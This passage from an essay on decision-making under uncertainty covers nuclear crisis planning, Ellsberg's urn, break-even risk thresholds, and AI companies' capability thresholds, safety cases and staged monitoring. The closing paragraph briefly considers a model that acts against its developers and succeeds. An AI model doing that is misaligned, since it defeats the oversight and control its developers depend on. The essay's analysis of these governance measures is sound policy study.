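Nelson and Montgomery call their way of planning without probabilities a possibilistic approach. In October 2022 they assumed that Putin might use a nuclear weapon and asked what he could gain. He would gain nothing from an all-out war, but a limited strike might appear to help him. They therefore wanted Western leaders to say that NATO did not threaten his regime, and to hint that it might if he used a nuclear weapon. A government could follow this advice without settling whether the probability was 2 percent or 20 percent.

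Nelson and Montgomery tell governments to concentrate on the "most salient" pathways, but a government could not follow that advice without some view of likelihood. Russian nuclear strikes on Ukraine and Brazil are both possible, and a government needs some sense of how likely each is to decide which deserves more attention. Nelson and Montgomery make this kind of judgment themselves when they say Putin would be more likely to use a nuclear weapon to show resolve than to win a battle. Salience is also an odd guide for them to choose. Earlier in the Brookings article, they suggest that analysts' probability estimates differ because different scenarios are prominent in their minds, and they count that against the estimates.

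The same difficulty arises with their advice about threats. They warn of a commitment trap, in which a leader who threatens nuclear use may have to carry out the threat to stay credible. NATO's own warnings could create a similar trap. A warning could deter Putin or commit NATO to a wider war, and whether it is worth giving depends on which is more likely.

McNamara had relied on something similar over Cuba. Instead of "probability logic" he used a kind of possibility logic. The mere possibility that an air strike would lead to nuclear war was reason enough to look for another option, and he supported a naval blockade. But a blockade could also have led to nuclear war, as the incident with the Soviet submarine suggests, and leaving the missiles in Cuba might have led to war later. If possibility were enough to rule out an option, McNamara would have had none left. He must have thought war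 was more likely after an air strike than after a blockade, even though he gave no figure for either.

A possibilistic approach, which asks how a disaster could happen without first asking how likely it is, works best before anyone has to set priorities. It may uncover ways a disaster could happen that a forecaster would have dismissed. But a government that can't prevent them all has to rank them, and a list of possibilities doesn't provide a ranking.

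### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND, described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Most would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers betting on red to betting on black should think that there are fewer than 30 black balls. But if she also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", she should think that there are more than 30, since yellow appears in both bets. Each time, she picks the bet whose odds she knows, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. It violates Savage's consistency conditions, but Ellsberg reported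 that many thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices even after he had explained the conflict.

One rule that produces these choices is to take the option whose worst case is best. There might be no black balls, so a bet on black could have no chance of winning, while a bet on red always has one chance in three. The rule seems well suited to nuclear war and AI catastrophe, where people can often agree on a range for the probability but not on a single figure.

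But the rule can give opposite answers to the same policy question. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. The first would remove a known 0.2 percent annual risk of a deadly epidemic. The second would remove the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill as many people, but whose annual probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1 percent. If officials compare the worst-case benefits, they should fund the epidemic programme, because there might be no AI risk to remove. If they compare the worst-case dangers that remain, they should fund the AI programme, because it would leave a 0.2 percent risk of an epidemic, while the epidemic programme could leave a 1 percent risk from AI.

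The urn bet has an obvious starting point, winning nothing, but in policy someone has to choose the starting point, and people who dislike uncertainty can disagree completely about it. Ambiguity aversion therefore can't explain by itself why ignorance should lead to restraint with nuclear weapons or freedom for AI companies.

### When the number changes the decision

Often a government doesn't need to know the probability, only whether it is above or below some level. Suppose a measure would halve the annual probability p of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost L and the measure costs C a year, the measure is worth having when

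p × L / 2 > C, or p > 2C / L

Say the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year.

| Annual probability | Value of halving it | If the measure costs $2 billion a year | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 billion a year | Adopt | Reject | Reject |
| 0.1% | $50 billion a year | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| 1% | $500 billion a year | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |

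People whose estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree about the cheapest and most expensive measures. They disagree only about the $20 billion measure, which is worth having if the probability is above 0.04 percent. Someone who says 0.1 percent and someone who says 1 percent would both support it. Acton's official deciding whether to arm Ukraine for a campaign in Crimea was in a harder position, because the estimates lay on both sides of the probability at which the decision would change.

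The probability is only one of the uncertain numbers. If the $20 billion measure cuts the risk by a tenth instead of a half, it is worth adopting only when the probability is above 0.2 percent, and the person who said 0.1 percent should reject it. If the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion because of the lives of future generations, every level in the example falls by a factor of ten. People who disagree about adopting the measure may seem to disagree about p when they really disagree about L, or about whether the measure works.

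Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This test is strict. At an annual probability of 0.001 percent, halving the risk is worth only $500 million, so even the $2 billion measure fails. The measures that pass, such as fixing software flaws that ordinary criminals also exploit, have other benefits. A reader of their essay replied that the uncertainty runs in both directions, and asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A set of measures could pass the test and still be far too small if the true probability is 1 percent.

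Another way to use a range is to compare the worst mistake each choice could lead to. If the probability lies between 0.01 and 1 percent, a government that adopts the $20 billion measure wastes at most $15 billion a year, while one that rejects it could lose $480 billion. Adopting the measure therefore looks safer.

Wrongly adopting a measure that costs $200 billion loses at most $195 billion, and wrongly rejecting it loses at most $300 billion, so following the rule still means adopting it. But if the highest probability in the range is 0.5 percent, wrongly rejecting the measure loses at most $50 billion, and following the rule means rejecting it. The decision therefore depends on the highest probability that anyone takes seriously. Eighty years without nuclear use at least make a rate of nuclear war above a few percent a year hard to believe. There is no comparable limit for AI, so the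 person with the highest estimate could decide the policy.

Some choices don't require a probability. If two measures cost the same and act on the same danger, the one that removes the larger share of it is better, however large the danger is. If a measure has almost no drawbacks, it is enough to know that it lowers the risk. For example, a company that can train an AI system equally well offline doesn't need to estimate how likely the system is to misuse internet access.

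When measures address different dangers, a government cannot choose between them just by knowing that each lowers risk. Suppose the same money could cut the risk of nuclear war by a tenth or halve the risk of an equally bad AI catastrophe. The nuclear measure is better only if nuclear war is more than five times as likely as the AI catastrophe, so the government needs to know the ratio of the two probabilities, but not either probability by itself.

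### Thresholds and safety cases

AI companies have mostly avoided stating the probability of a catastrophe. Their safety policies instead describe capabilities that, if a model had them, would require the company to add protections or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluator METR, finds such capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

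Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", safeguards must also cover its development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

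Such a claim is easier to check than a p(doom). Testers can give the model a protected system and see within days or weeks whether it breaks in. But the threshold doesn't specify how often anyone would use the ability, how much damage they would do, or how small a risk counts as "sufficiently" reduced. Whoever decided that this level of skill was the dangerous one must also have relied on some view of what was likely to follow.

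Uncertainty about the tests also brings probability back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Suppose testers think there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A company that wants to be 99 percent sure it doesn't will treat the threshold as crossed, while one satisfied with 95 percent will not. The phrase "unable to rule out" leaves that standard unspecified. As models become more capable, testers will be able to rule out less, and if every new model triggers the rule, companies can't use it to decide which needs the most attention.

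Anthropic's experience in November 2026 shows that a threshold may not remove the need to forecast. One of its thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

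A company has good reason to act on an expectation here, because if research does speed up, waiting to measure a doubling will leave it with less time to prepare than it planned for. But this means Anthropic was relying on a forecast, and outsiders can't tell from the statement whether it thought a doubling was 60 percent likely or nearly certain.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability,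 which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Such a review can show that a safeguard is untested, which a single probability would hide. But OpenAI both makes the case that a model is safe and decides whether to accept it, and without a stated limit, outsiders will find it hard to say that the company accepted too much risk.

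European rules go somewhat further. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for estimates of how likely and how severe each major risk is, though companies may give these in words or broad bands. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the Code, OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. The harms covered start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, far below human extinction. The published tiers describe what a model can do and give no probabilities, and OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

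At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), one measure would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, but the company left the exact threshold open. The threshold would be a numerical limit on ability, and two models with the same perplexity could carry very different risks if one had better safeguards.

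Others have proposed limits on the risk itself. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds. Companies would rely mainly on the thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Suppose a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If ten groups a year would attempt one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If a thousand groups would, the most it may add to each group's chance is 1 in 10 million. To choose a capability threshold, the company has to estimate how many groups would try. For loss of control there are no attackers to count, so the company would have to estimate how likely the model is to act against its developers and succeed.
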